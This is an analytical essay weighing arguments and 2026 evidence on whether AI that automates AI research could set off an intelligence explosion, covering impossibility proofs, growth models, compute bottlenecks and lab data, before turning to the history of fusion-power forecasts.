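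They also set a low standard for success. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours in some situation would be human-like. Picking at random would succeed 1% of the time, and Ingenia's program only has to beat this by some margin. The margin can shrink as situations get more complex, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. She also doesn't have to succeed every time she tries.

Van Rooij and colleagues say they have proved that this is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow so quickly with the complexity of the situations that no realistic amount would be enough. Their proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer gets sample inputs with yes-or-no labels and a guarantee that either some small, fast program predicts the labels perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. It has to determine which is true. An earlier result in Hirahara's *NP-Hardness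 of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* implies that this problem is intractable under standard assumptions.

Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could feed it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the program it produced on new samples. If the program beat a coin toss, she would know that a perfect program existed, and if it never did, she would know that none existed. She would then have a fast solution to a problem that has none, so she can't have a fast learning method.

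If this were sound, it would exclude human-like AI made by learning from human data. Van Rooij and colleagues go further and say that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, or even a coherent part of one. They also rule out building it piece by piece, since someone who could make the pieces and put them together quickly would have solved the whole problem quickly.

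*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof is flawed because the examples change halfway through. Ingenia starts with examples of human behaviour, but in the proof her method receives samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate quickly. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail completely on those samples, and then there is no contradiction. Requiring the method to work on every such pattern would be a different and much harder task, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no fast method can learn everything.

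To show the flaw, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that computers can't feasibly learn to label those photographs, which they have done well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

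The underlying problem is that "intractable" describes the worst case. Every fast method fails on *some* inputs, but those may not be the inputs people care about. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is hard in this sense, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible route. *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* describes how better algorithms, machine learning and hardware have brought many such problems within practical reach.

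Repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. A repaired proof would also have to account for the biases built into every learning method. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a structure suited to images, and some other structure may suit human behaviour. Another approach would be to find a part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. For example, people can encrypt messages with a secret key, and no program could learn to predict the result without the key. But this has little bearing on whether a program could learn to think. Guerzhoy adds that he hasn't proved the opposite either, so human behaviour may still turn out to be too hard to learn.

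Nature has already produced people, which is some evidence against that. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that if no physical process could feasibly produce creatures with human-level language, then either the usual assumptions about hard problems are false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that their theorem doesn't apply to evolution, because evolution didn't learn from examples of human behaviour. But then there is an easier route to human-level intelligence, and engineers might be able to take it too.

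The theorem is also about AI that behaves like humans. Van Rooij and colleagues predict that rigorous tests will keep finding differences between the behavior of AI systems and that of people, and they may well be right. But an AI that did research far better than any person, in ways no person would, could fail such tests and still start an intelligence explosion. So even a repaired proof would leave open whether AI research can speed itself up.

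### The hardness assumption that fell

Arguments like this one depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. The best known is that P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. A computer can easily check whether 300 Facebook users are all friends with each other, but nobody knows a significantly faster way to find such a group than trying every group of 300. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who gives this example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), believes that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

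A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, in which a computer gets a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" and has to decide whether some setting of the *n* variables meets all of them. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no method could do fundamentally better, meaning that there is a fixed number *c* above zero such that every method needs 2ᶜⁿ steps.

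OpenAI's AI refuted this by finding a faster method, and Anthropic also published a refutation. Fortnow explained the consequences in a post called "The Exponential Time Refutation". In the new method, the exponent grows like *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*), which shrinks as a fraction of *n* as *n* grows, but very slowly. Ignoring the constant in the formula and using base-2 logarithms, the exponent for a million variables is still about 97% of *n*. Fortnow expects that the method will never beat the programs people already use for such problems.

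The refutation also disproves the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, because that hypothesis implies the original. Researchers had used the two hypotheses to derive many other hardness results, including one about finding groups of mutual friends. Those results no longer have the hypotheses to support them, but they may still be true.

P versus NP is still open. The new method is far too slow to count as "quick" in the sense that defines P. It also doesn't help with some other hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, because rewriting them as 3-SAT adds too many variables. The result that van Rooij and colleagues built on assumes that even computers allowed to make random choices can't solve every NP problem quickly. It doesn't assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the refutation doesn't affect it. Their argument and Guerzhoy's objection are both as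 strong as they were before October.

However, expert belief now looks like a weaker reason to treat a hardness assumption as safe. About two years earlier, William Gasarch, who writes Computational Complexity with Fortnow, had drafted a post that called three such assumptions widely believed. All three were disproved in October 2026, when an Anthropic model also beat the supposed speed limits for two everyday computing problems. The margins were tiny. For one problem, the limit went from *n*² steps to *n*^1.9992. Gasarch took consolation that another favourite, the Unique Games Conjecture, had been proved true.

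That proof, also by OpenAI's AI, shows that some problems are harder than anyone had been able to prove. It concerns systems of simple equations in which some solution satisfies 99% of the equations. Even finding a solution that satisfies 1% of them is as hard as the hardest problems in NP, as the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz explains in the talk abstract that Aaronson posted.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh makes a more modest argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. He concedes that AI often gets round worst-case hardness with rules of thumb, but says there are limits to how good those can be. The Unique Games proof supports his argument by confirming that such limits exist for many problems, at least in the worst case. However, human researchers face the same limits and have still made progress in AI. For an explosion, AI only has to make that kind of progress much faster.

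### How far away the physical limits are

Physics sets limits that no machine can exceed. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes an argument based on these limits by Jeff Hawkins, an inventor and brain researcher. He said that a computer able to design computers faster than itself might speed up improvement for a while, but that there are limits to how big and fast computers can get, and that exponential growth uses up exponentially more matter and energy.

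That excludes infinite capability, which few people defend, but Hawkins concedes that growth could continue "for a while", and that is the part that matters. How long it could continue depends on how far today's minds are from the physical limits. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and a computer using the same power could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. A common rough estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. If each operation takes several erasures, the limit at 20 watts is roughly a million times what the brain does, and a data centre can use far more power than that. Signal speed leaves a similar margin, since light travels more than a million times faster than nerve impulses.

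The brain estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, but that would still leave plenty of room for improvement. Yudkowsky calls the general mistake "bounded, therefore harmless". He points out that a supernova isn't infinitely hot either, but a fireproof suit won't protect you from one.

A million times more computation wouldn't necessarily mean a million times more intelligence. Adapting a line of Vinge's, Walsh says that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He suggests that intelligence may have limits of its own, like the apparent limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships in human social groups. Nobody has measured such a limit on intelligence. Walsh sees no reason to think that humans are near one, but no strong reason to think it is far above us either.

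### Chollet's case that intelligence can't explode alone

The best-known argument about intelligence itself comes from *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, a 2017 essay by François Chollet, who created the programming tool Keras. He wrote that intelligence is always part of a larger system. His examples were a human brain in an octopus's body, which might not survive for long, and a clever child raised in the jungle, who never learns to read. It took a whole civilisation to develop AI, so he saw no reason to expect that a single AI could build a better one on its own.

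He supported this with a theorem known as "no free lunch", which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Chollet inferred that there is no such thing as general intelligence. But most of those possible problems have no pattern. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky uses the example of a coin that may be biased. A simple eighteenth-century rule estimates the chance of heads, after M heads and N tails, as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about two in three. If every sequence of tosses were equally likely, this rule would be worthless, because you couldn't use past tosses to predict the next one. It works for real biased coins because their future tosses resemble their past ones. Chollet's use of the theorem has the same defect as the Ingenia proof, in that both treat real-world problems as if they could be anything.

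Chollet also argued that if intelligence were what mattered, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power, and mostly they don't. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who agreed with parts of the essay but not with its title, accepted that intelligence alone rarely makes individuals influential. Yudkowsky answered that human brains are all nearly the same size and design, so the differences between people reveal little about what a very different mind could do. Nobody could have worked out Go strategy alone and beaten the world's best players, yet AlphaGo Zero did it in three days. This example refutes the general rule, but it doesn't show that AI research will go the same way, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner and AI research has neither.

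Chollet's argument depends mostly on his remaining claim, that civilisation has long been improving itself, with better tools helping to make better tools. In his view, this has produced steady progress rather than an explosion because something always becomes a bottleneck. He thought physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as it had from 1900 to 1950, even though research takes more and more effort as knowledge grows.

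Barak disagreed, arguing that science has been accelerating because scientists use its results to do more science. Yudkowsky pointed to the world economy, whose growth has been far from linear, but he broadly accepted that recent scientific progress has been linear and blamed badly run human institutions. Economic output doesn't measure scientific progress, and it isn't clear that anything does. Walsh observes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the same goes for discoveries in physics.

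If Chollet is right that science has moved at a constant pace while the effort going into it has multiplied, then each advance takes more effort than the last, but more effort still produces faster progress. AI could add effort far more quickly than universities can train scientists. Yudkowsky guesses that running AI researchers' brains a thousand times faster might speed up progress only fiftyfold, because experiments would slow them down. Fifty years of progress in one year would still be an intelligence explosion by most people's standards. The fiftyfold figure is only a guess, but Chollet gives no reason to think there would be no speedup at all.

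### Walsh's doubts about the runaway

Walsh's argument is harder to dismiss because he claimed only that an intelligence explosion was improbable. He still expected machines to reach superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years. One of his reasons is that people who predict an explosion treat human intelligence as a special threshold, when it is just one point on a scale that runs from cockroaches upwards. But roughly that level does matter, because people do AI research now and AI has to match them at it before it can take over the work. Walsh is right that matching them wouldn't by itself guarantee an explosion.

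Walsh considers another of his arguments among the strongest. Like Liu and colleagues, he distinguishes getting better at a task from getting better at improving. A student can learn algebra in a year, but nobody has found a quick way to become a much better learner in general. When Walsh wrote, deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but, as he put it, "The deep learning algorithms have not improved themselves." That was a fair point at the time. AI has since found better algorithms for training neural networks, so the barrier isn't absolute, though Walsh could still say that this kind of improvement is slow.

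Walsh also expects diminishing returns, either because the easy improvements come first or because the problems get harder as researchers go deeper, an effect that Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, called the "complexity brake". Walsh's example is another series in which each gain is half the last, so intelligence levels off at double its original level. If the gains shrink more slowly, the ceiling is much higher. For example, if the first improvement is 50% of the original level and each later one is 90% as large as the last, intelligence approaches six times the original level. Walsh doesn't measure how fast improvements shrink in AI research. A ceiling also doesn't determine how quickly a system would reach it. AI could achieve in one year a sixfold gain that would have taken human researchers ten.

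## When AI that builds AI would speed up without human help

How quickly AI could climb towards any ceiling depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next one. Most modellers describe this with one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it grows, and k sets the overall pace. The returns exponent, r, sets how strongly current capability raises the speed of further improvement. With r = 0, better AI doesn't speed up improvement, so capability grows at a constant rate. With r = 1, AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, which gives exponential growth, like savings at a fixed interest rate. With r above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the speed of improvement.

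### Three curves from one equation

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. Capability then grows like this:

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |

The columns use the formulas (1 + t/2)², eᵗ and 1/(1 − t/2)². The last one divides by zero at two years, so its curve has a vertical asymptote there, called a finite-time singularity. The other two keep rising forever but never reach infinity.

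After six months, though, the three curves are within about 14% of each other, so anyone whose measurements are off by that much couldn't tell a runaway from a slowdown.

Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before it. With r = 1.5, the first doubling takes 7 months, the second 5 and the third 3.5, and all the doublings together fit into 24 months. With r = 1, every doubling takes 8.3 months. With r = 0.5, the first takes 10 months and the second takes 14.

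### Where r comes from

Ord explains r with a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ accounts for crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers, because people duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The higher β is, the more research the next 10% improvement takes once the easy improvements have been made.

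In several recent models, A is the efficiency with which AI uses computing power, and AI does all the research. If an AI researcher needs half as much computing power as before, the same chips can run twice as many of them. So L = CA, where C is the computing power available for research, and Jones's equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If nobody adds chips, C is constant and r = 1 + λ − β, so growth accelerates without outside help when λ is larger than β. Doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies their research output by 2^λ, but it also makes the next percentage gain 2^β times as hard. With λ = 0.6, each doubling takes less time than the last if β = 0.4 (r = 1.2) and more time if β = 0.8 (r = 0.8).

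This model increases the number of AI researchers but not their intelligence. Ord calls it a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. But the model also assumes that AI does all the research from the start, and that researchers can keep making progress with the same chips, however many researchers there are.

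### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

In the basic equation, any r above 1 leads to infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this comes from using a power of A. Suppose instead that capability grows at some other speed f(A). A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up all the gains gives the time needed to reach infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

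If this total is finite, the curve has a finite-time singularity. For f(A) = A^1.5 starting at A = 1, the total is 2, which is why the example has an asymptote at two years. For f(A) = A, the total is infinite, so exponential growth has no such singularity.

Ord's intermediate case is f(A) = A log A. The percentage growth rate keeps rising with log A, but the integral is still infinite, so capability stays finite at every date. Starting from 2, with time in years, capability reaches about 7 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. This could happen if AI researchers picked up ideas from one another, making each one's productivity proportional to the logarithm of their number. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who did more than most to popularise the singularity, preferred this form because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

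A rising growth rate isn't a sign that a singularity is coming. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than exponentially but never become infinite.

### Generation time

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but a new model can't help build its successor until the model itself is finished. Ord calls the length of one cycle of the loop the "generation time".

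If every turn takes 6 months, capability can't become infinite by any date, however large the gains, because only a finite number of turns will have happened by then. If the turns take 6 months, then 3, then 1.5 and so on, infinitely many fit into a year, and capability would reach infinity by the end of it even if each turn added only the same fixed amount.

The turns also have to shrink quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. Suppose each turn takes 6 months divided by its number, so the turns last 6 months, 3, 2, 1.5, 1.2 and so on. The first hundred take about 31 months. The length of a turn still falls towards zero, but the total time grows without limit as more turns are added.

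Ord thinks it very unlikely that people or machines could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but improving the main training process takes months, and replacing today's machines for printing chips could take decades. The quickest improvements affect only a small part of what makes AI better, so their gains would soon run out. He therefore finds it plausible that growth in an intelligence explosion would accelerate while AI shortened generation times, settle into a fast exponential once they could get no shorter, and finally level off.

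An intelligence explosion could happen entirely within those phases. If each turn took two weeks instead of six months and brought the same gain as before, 13 turns would fit into six months and produce as much progress as used to take six and a half years.

### What diminishing returns do to the loop

The models don't show whether the real loop is strong enough. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, some observers see researchers' growing use of AI as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see AI as a useful tool, like a spreadsheet that replaces paper.

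Thorstad has made the most detailed philosophical case against a strong loop. He questions the claim that sustained, accelerating growth will take AI two or three orders of magnitude beyond human intelligence. He gives five reasons: the claim needs extraordinary evidence, good ideas get harder to find, one bottleneck can hold up everything else, resources and physics set limits, and intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

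His evidence about ideas comes from other fields. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than 40 approved drugs for every billion dollars of research, after inflation, but by the 2000s they got fewer than one. Computer chips are his closest comparison to AI. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry put far more labour and money into research as the productivity of that research fell by a factor of 18.

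But the model already includes falling productivity, as β. Growth speeds up when β is smaller than λ, and the chip figures suggest that it was much smaller. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, while research got 18 times harder, which is a little over four doublings. Each doubling of transistors therefore made the next one only about 14% harder. If every doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, r would have been about 1.8 without crowding and 1.4 with λ = 0.5, so Thorstad's example of diminishing returns would have produced an explosion.

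That didn't happen, because better chips didn't do chip research. They also wouldn't have supplied the increasingly expensive laboratories and factories the research needed. The comparison therefore supports Thorstad's point about bottlenecks better than his point about ideas. He notes that if nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. This limit would rule out unlimited acceleration but still allow a decade of progress in a year.

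Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. In chess and Go, whether the gains are linear depends on the scale. Players' strength is usually measured in Elo points, which Ord notes are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a program that gains 400 points each decade improves linearly in points but exponentially in odds. Estimating r from a benchmark therefore requires first deciding what counts as twice as capable. For the feedback loop, the relevant scale is how much research the AI gets done.

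Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers is harder to answer. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argued that a small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Fast early growth often slows down. For example, in a well-known 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth, the number of people became infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

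### Whether AI research would run out of computing power

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a million of them sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how serious this problem is by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ, between researchers and computing power. σ is the percentage by which companies increase computing power per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power.

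When σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for example by designing better experiments. The loop can then speed up on its own if λ is larger than β. When σ is below 1, extra researchers add less and less, and the total they can add has a ceiling. An explosion without new chips would then require ideas to get easier to find as AI improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

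One study used figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Its main model estimated σ, which measures how easily research labor can substitute for computing power, at 2.58. At that value, limited computing power shouldn't block an explosion. A second version instead counted how many experiments at nearly the size of the largest models each company had the computing power to run. It gave a σ of −0.10, which the theory doesn't allow but which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers doesn't help unless the company can also run more large experiments.

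The two results differ because the largest models grew so fast. Chips got cheaper compared with wages, and companies used far more of them per employee, which looks like substituting chips for employees. But the price of one experiment at the largest scale rose faster than wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing. That suggests they couldn't do without the experiments.

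We can't tell from these data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they estimated it as a third of each company's training computing. They took that fraction from a news report about OpenAI in 2024 and applied it to every company in every year. The second version therefore assumes a constant number of large experiments, although this was one of the things to be measured. Many of the wages are also estimates, from job advertisements and similar sources. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, the main estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1, though they describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar.

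Much depends on whether small experiments predict the results of large ones. If AI became better than people at making these predictions, it could make more progress with the same chips.

METR's newer assessment of Anthropic found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Tom Davidson, who models intelligence explosions at the research organisation Forethought, points out that growth in the company's training computing hadn't sped up at the same time. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he takes this as evidence against the most extreme bottleneck view, which holds that extra research labour hardly helps unless growth in computing speeds up too. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power would cap progress at several times today's pace. At five times today's pace, two years of progress would take about five months, so even a capped loop could meet a modest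 definition of an intelligence explosion.

### How strong the loop was in 2026

Naam asked whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would keep accelerating. From the data available in September, he estimated that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argued that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

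AI that improves AI is roughly like a microphone near a loudspeaker, which howls only if each trip round the loop returns at least as much sound as went in. If each improvement in AI led to another only a fifth as large, a 10% improvement would lead to another 2%, then 0.4%, and so on, for a total of 12.5%. AI would keep helping to improve itself without causing runaway growth.

Noah Smith, who is agnostic, warns in his introduction to Naam's article that the case "necessarily rests on a lot of assumptions", and Naam himself asks for better data. Naam also made his estimate before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which led Davidson to raise his own estimate of the loop's strength. Davidson was most surprised by how much extra research labour Anthropic had got from its AI. Over the same period, its models had improved by only about two years' worth of ordinary progress on a general capability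 index, and he would have expected such a gain in labour to require far more improvement. He was less impressed by the evidence on computing bottlenecks and concluded that it "could still go either way".

The day after Naam's article appeared, a group including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark took a different view in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They cite Anthropic's report that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely finished research tasks that would take its staff days.

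GovAI argues that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and that companies could add the equivalent of millions more by running many copies of an AI that can do research. It thinks preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

The rise from 1% to 26% is a large increase in AI's share of the labour, but it doesn't measure how much progress that labour produces, which is what Naam doubts. A share of the work is also a poor guide to speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did everything else at their usual pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the speed-up would therefore come from automating the last few tasks, which are likely to be the hardest. Both companies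 were also reporting on themselves.

Direct estimates of productivity have the same problem. METR (2026) lists two based on self-reports, Anthropic's of about fourfold and METR's own of about twofold. Both came with warnings, because experiments comparing researchers with and without AI are very hard to run. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa instead starts from Anthropic's report that each contributor was adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies a productivity gain of more than twofold. All these figures describe how much AI helps at one moment, but a self-sustaining loop requires that help to keep growing faster than the problems get harder.

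### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published data that seemed to show such an acceleration. The data covered the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all of which OpenAI had tested on the same sample of its own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen.

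Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines with a bend between them to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the models' perplexity (in effect, the number of equally likely options they were choosing between) went from falling by 2% a year to falling by 14% a year.

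The steep part covers only about nine months, so it can't include many models. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) also offered a more mundane explanation for it. He recalled that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Then, in about March 2026, it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, human researchers had made ordinary progress all along, and the company finally fixed its problems, applied what it had learned and used computing power it hadn't been able to exploit before. He doesn't claim to know that this happened, but he thinks Cotra and colleagues should have treated it as the default explanation.

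This is hard to check with the published rates. At the earlier pace, two years of delayed progress would lower the loss by about 0.04, while the later pace lowers it by about 0.12 in nine months, so the delay would explain only part of the fall. But if OpenAI was stuck for two years, the earlier pace was unusually slow, and the delay could explain much more.

Two broader capability indexes didn't bend along with the loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR researchers hypothesized that this was because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as written reasoning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in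 which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A lower loss is therefore good evidence that the base model has improved, but weaker evidence that the finished model is better at AI research.

The capability indexes have also jumped suddenly in the past. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the AI-tracking research group Epoch AI, fitted several curves to four measures and compared how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

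This suggests another explanation for the speed-up at Anthropic. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so perhaps Anthropic just benefited later from large-scale reasoning training. METR's team attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but outsiders can't see much of the evidence.

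Anthropic's pace should settle at its new, higher level if nostalgebraist is right, but keep rising as the models improve if AI is causing the speedup. A few more generations of models should make it clearer which is happening, though another one-off improvement in training could make the cause hard to identify again.

### What AI researchers expect

People who build AI see evidence that outsiders don't, so their opinions might be informative. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

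Only two researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but scepticism about explosive growth because of technical constraints came up in 16 of the interviews. Eleven researchers mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and they often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of both.

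Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers had watched one objection after another fail, but their employers need to impress investors, and believers in AI are more likely to take those jobs. Academics remembered decades of broken promises about AI, but one participant said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risked being ridiculed as "a bit of a crackpot".

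The sample can't show how common either view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven agreed to take part. They found some participants by searching for papers on intelligence explosions and others through personal recommendations. One author decided how to group the answers, and the AI model Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts.

The answers are also more than a year old. Field and colleagues asked participants what evidence would change their minds, and the most common answers involved coding, often the length of the tasks AI could finish alone. Some described progress from tasks of an hour or two to research projects of 40 hours or more. OpenAI's report of tasks that would take its staff days suggests that AI has already made much of that progress. Outsiders would find it much harder to check the participants' other concern, whether AI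 can choose which ideas are worth pursuing.

### The measurement that would separate the two sides

Thorstad, Naam and GovAI's researchers all accept that ideas get harder to find, but they disagree about whether more AI labour can make up for it. The most useful measurement would therefore be how long each successive doubling of AI's efficiency takes when AI does nearly all the research and the number of chips stays the same.

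Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If the next takes 9 months, r is about 1.4 and the loop is speeding up by itself. If it takes 15 months, r is about 0.7 and the loop is slowing down. Estimating r this way doesn't require separate estimates of crowding, difficulty and computing bottlenecks, because all of them affect the doubling time.

The result would be hard to interpret if r were close to 1. At r = 1.1, if one doubling took 12 months, the next would take 11.2, and ordinary noise could hide the difference. Even a precise result would apply only to the range tested, so Ord recommends also tracking how r changes and how far generation times can fall. He suggests governments could require the leading companies to report generation times for both main stages of training.

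No company is likely to stop buying chips for two years for an experiment, and people still do much of the research. A shorter test could at least address the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu couldn't pin down. A company could give some teams of AI researchers two or four times as many AI workers with the same chips, give other teams more chips with the same number of workers, and compare their progress. If extra workers achieved almost nothing without extra chips, Naam's side would have much better evidence than it has now. If the teams with extra workers progressed nearly as much as the teams with extra chips, the case for a self-sustaining loop would be much stronger.

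Existing benchmarks are a poor substitute for such a test. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how much real research AI has taken over, and propose tracking the extent of automation and its effects directly. METR similarly argues that AI may solve small research problems well without being able to improve the highly optimised methods that leading companies use. The test would need models nearly as large as the largest ones, and only a few companies have enough chips to run it.

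## What was forecast for fusion power, and what happened

People who doubt an intelligence explosion often compare it to fusion power. Physicists have been predicting dates for fusion since the early 1950s, and no fusion plant has yet supplied electricity to a grid. But the forecasts were about several different goals, and one well-known set of dates depended on budgets that fusion research never received.

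### What a fusion reactor has to do

Fusion joins two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one and releases energy. Nuclei repel each other because they all have a positive charge, so they fuse only when they collide at enormous speed, and even then most of them bounce off. The fuel therefore has to be extremely hot, and its nuclei need many chances to collide. How many they get depends on how tightly packed they are and how long the fuel stays hot. Physicists multiply the three quantities together and use the result, the "triple product", to compare experiments, as IFP's *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), a history from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, explains:

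temperature × density × confinement time

At a given temperature, fuel that is half as dense has to hold its heat for twice as long.

Most fusion projects use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because they fuse far more easily than any other fuel, but even they need to reach around 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei, and it would melt any solid container it touched. The sun's gravity holds its plasma together, but that requires the mass of a star. On Earth, researchers either hold the plasma in a magnetic field, usually inside a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak, or use lasers to crush a tiny pellet of fuel so fast that it fuses before it can fly apart.

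When someone announces that fusion works, they could mean any of four things:

1. Nuclei fuse in a laboratory.
2. The fuel releases more energy than the lasers or heaters deliver to it.
3. A plant generates more electricity than it uses.
4. The plant does this at a price people will pay.

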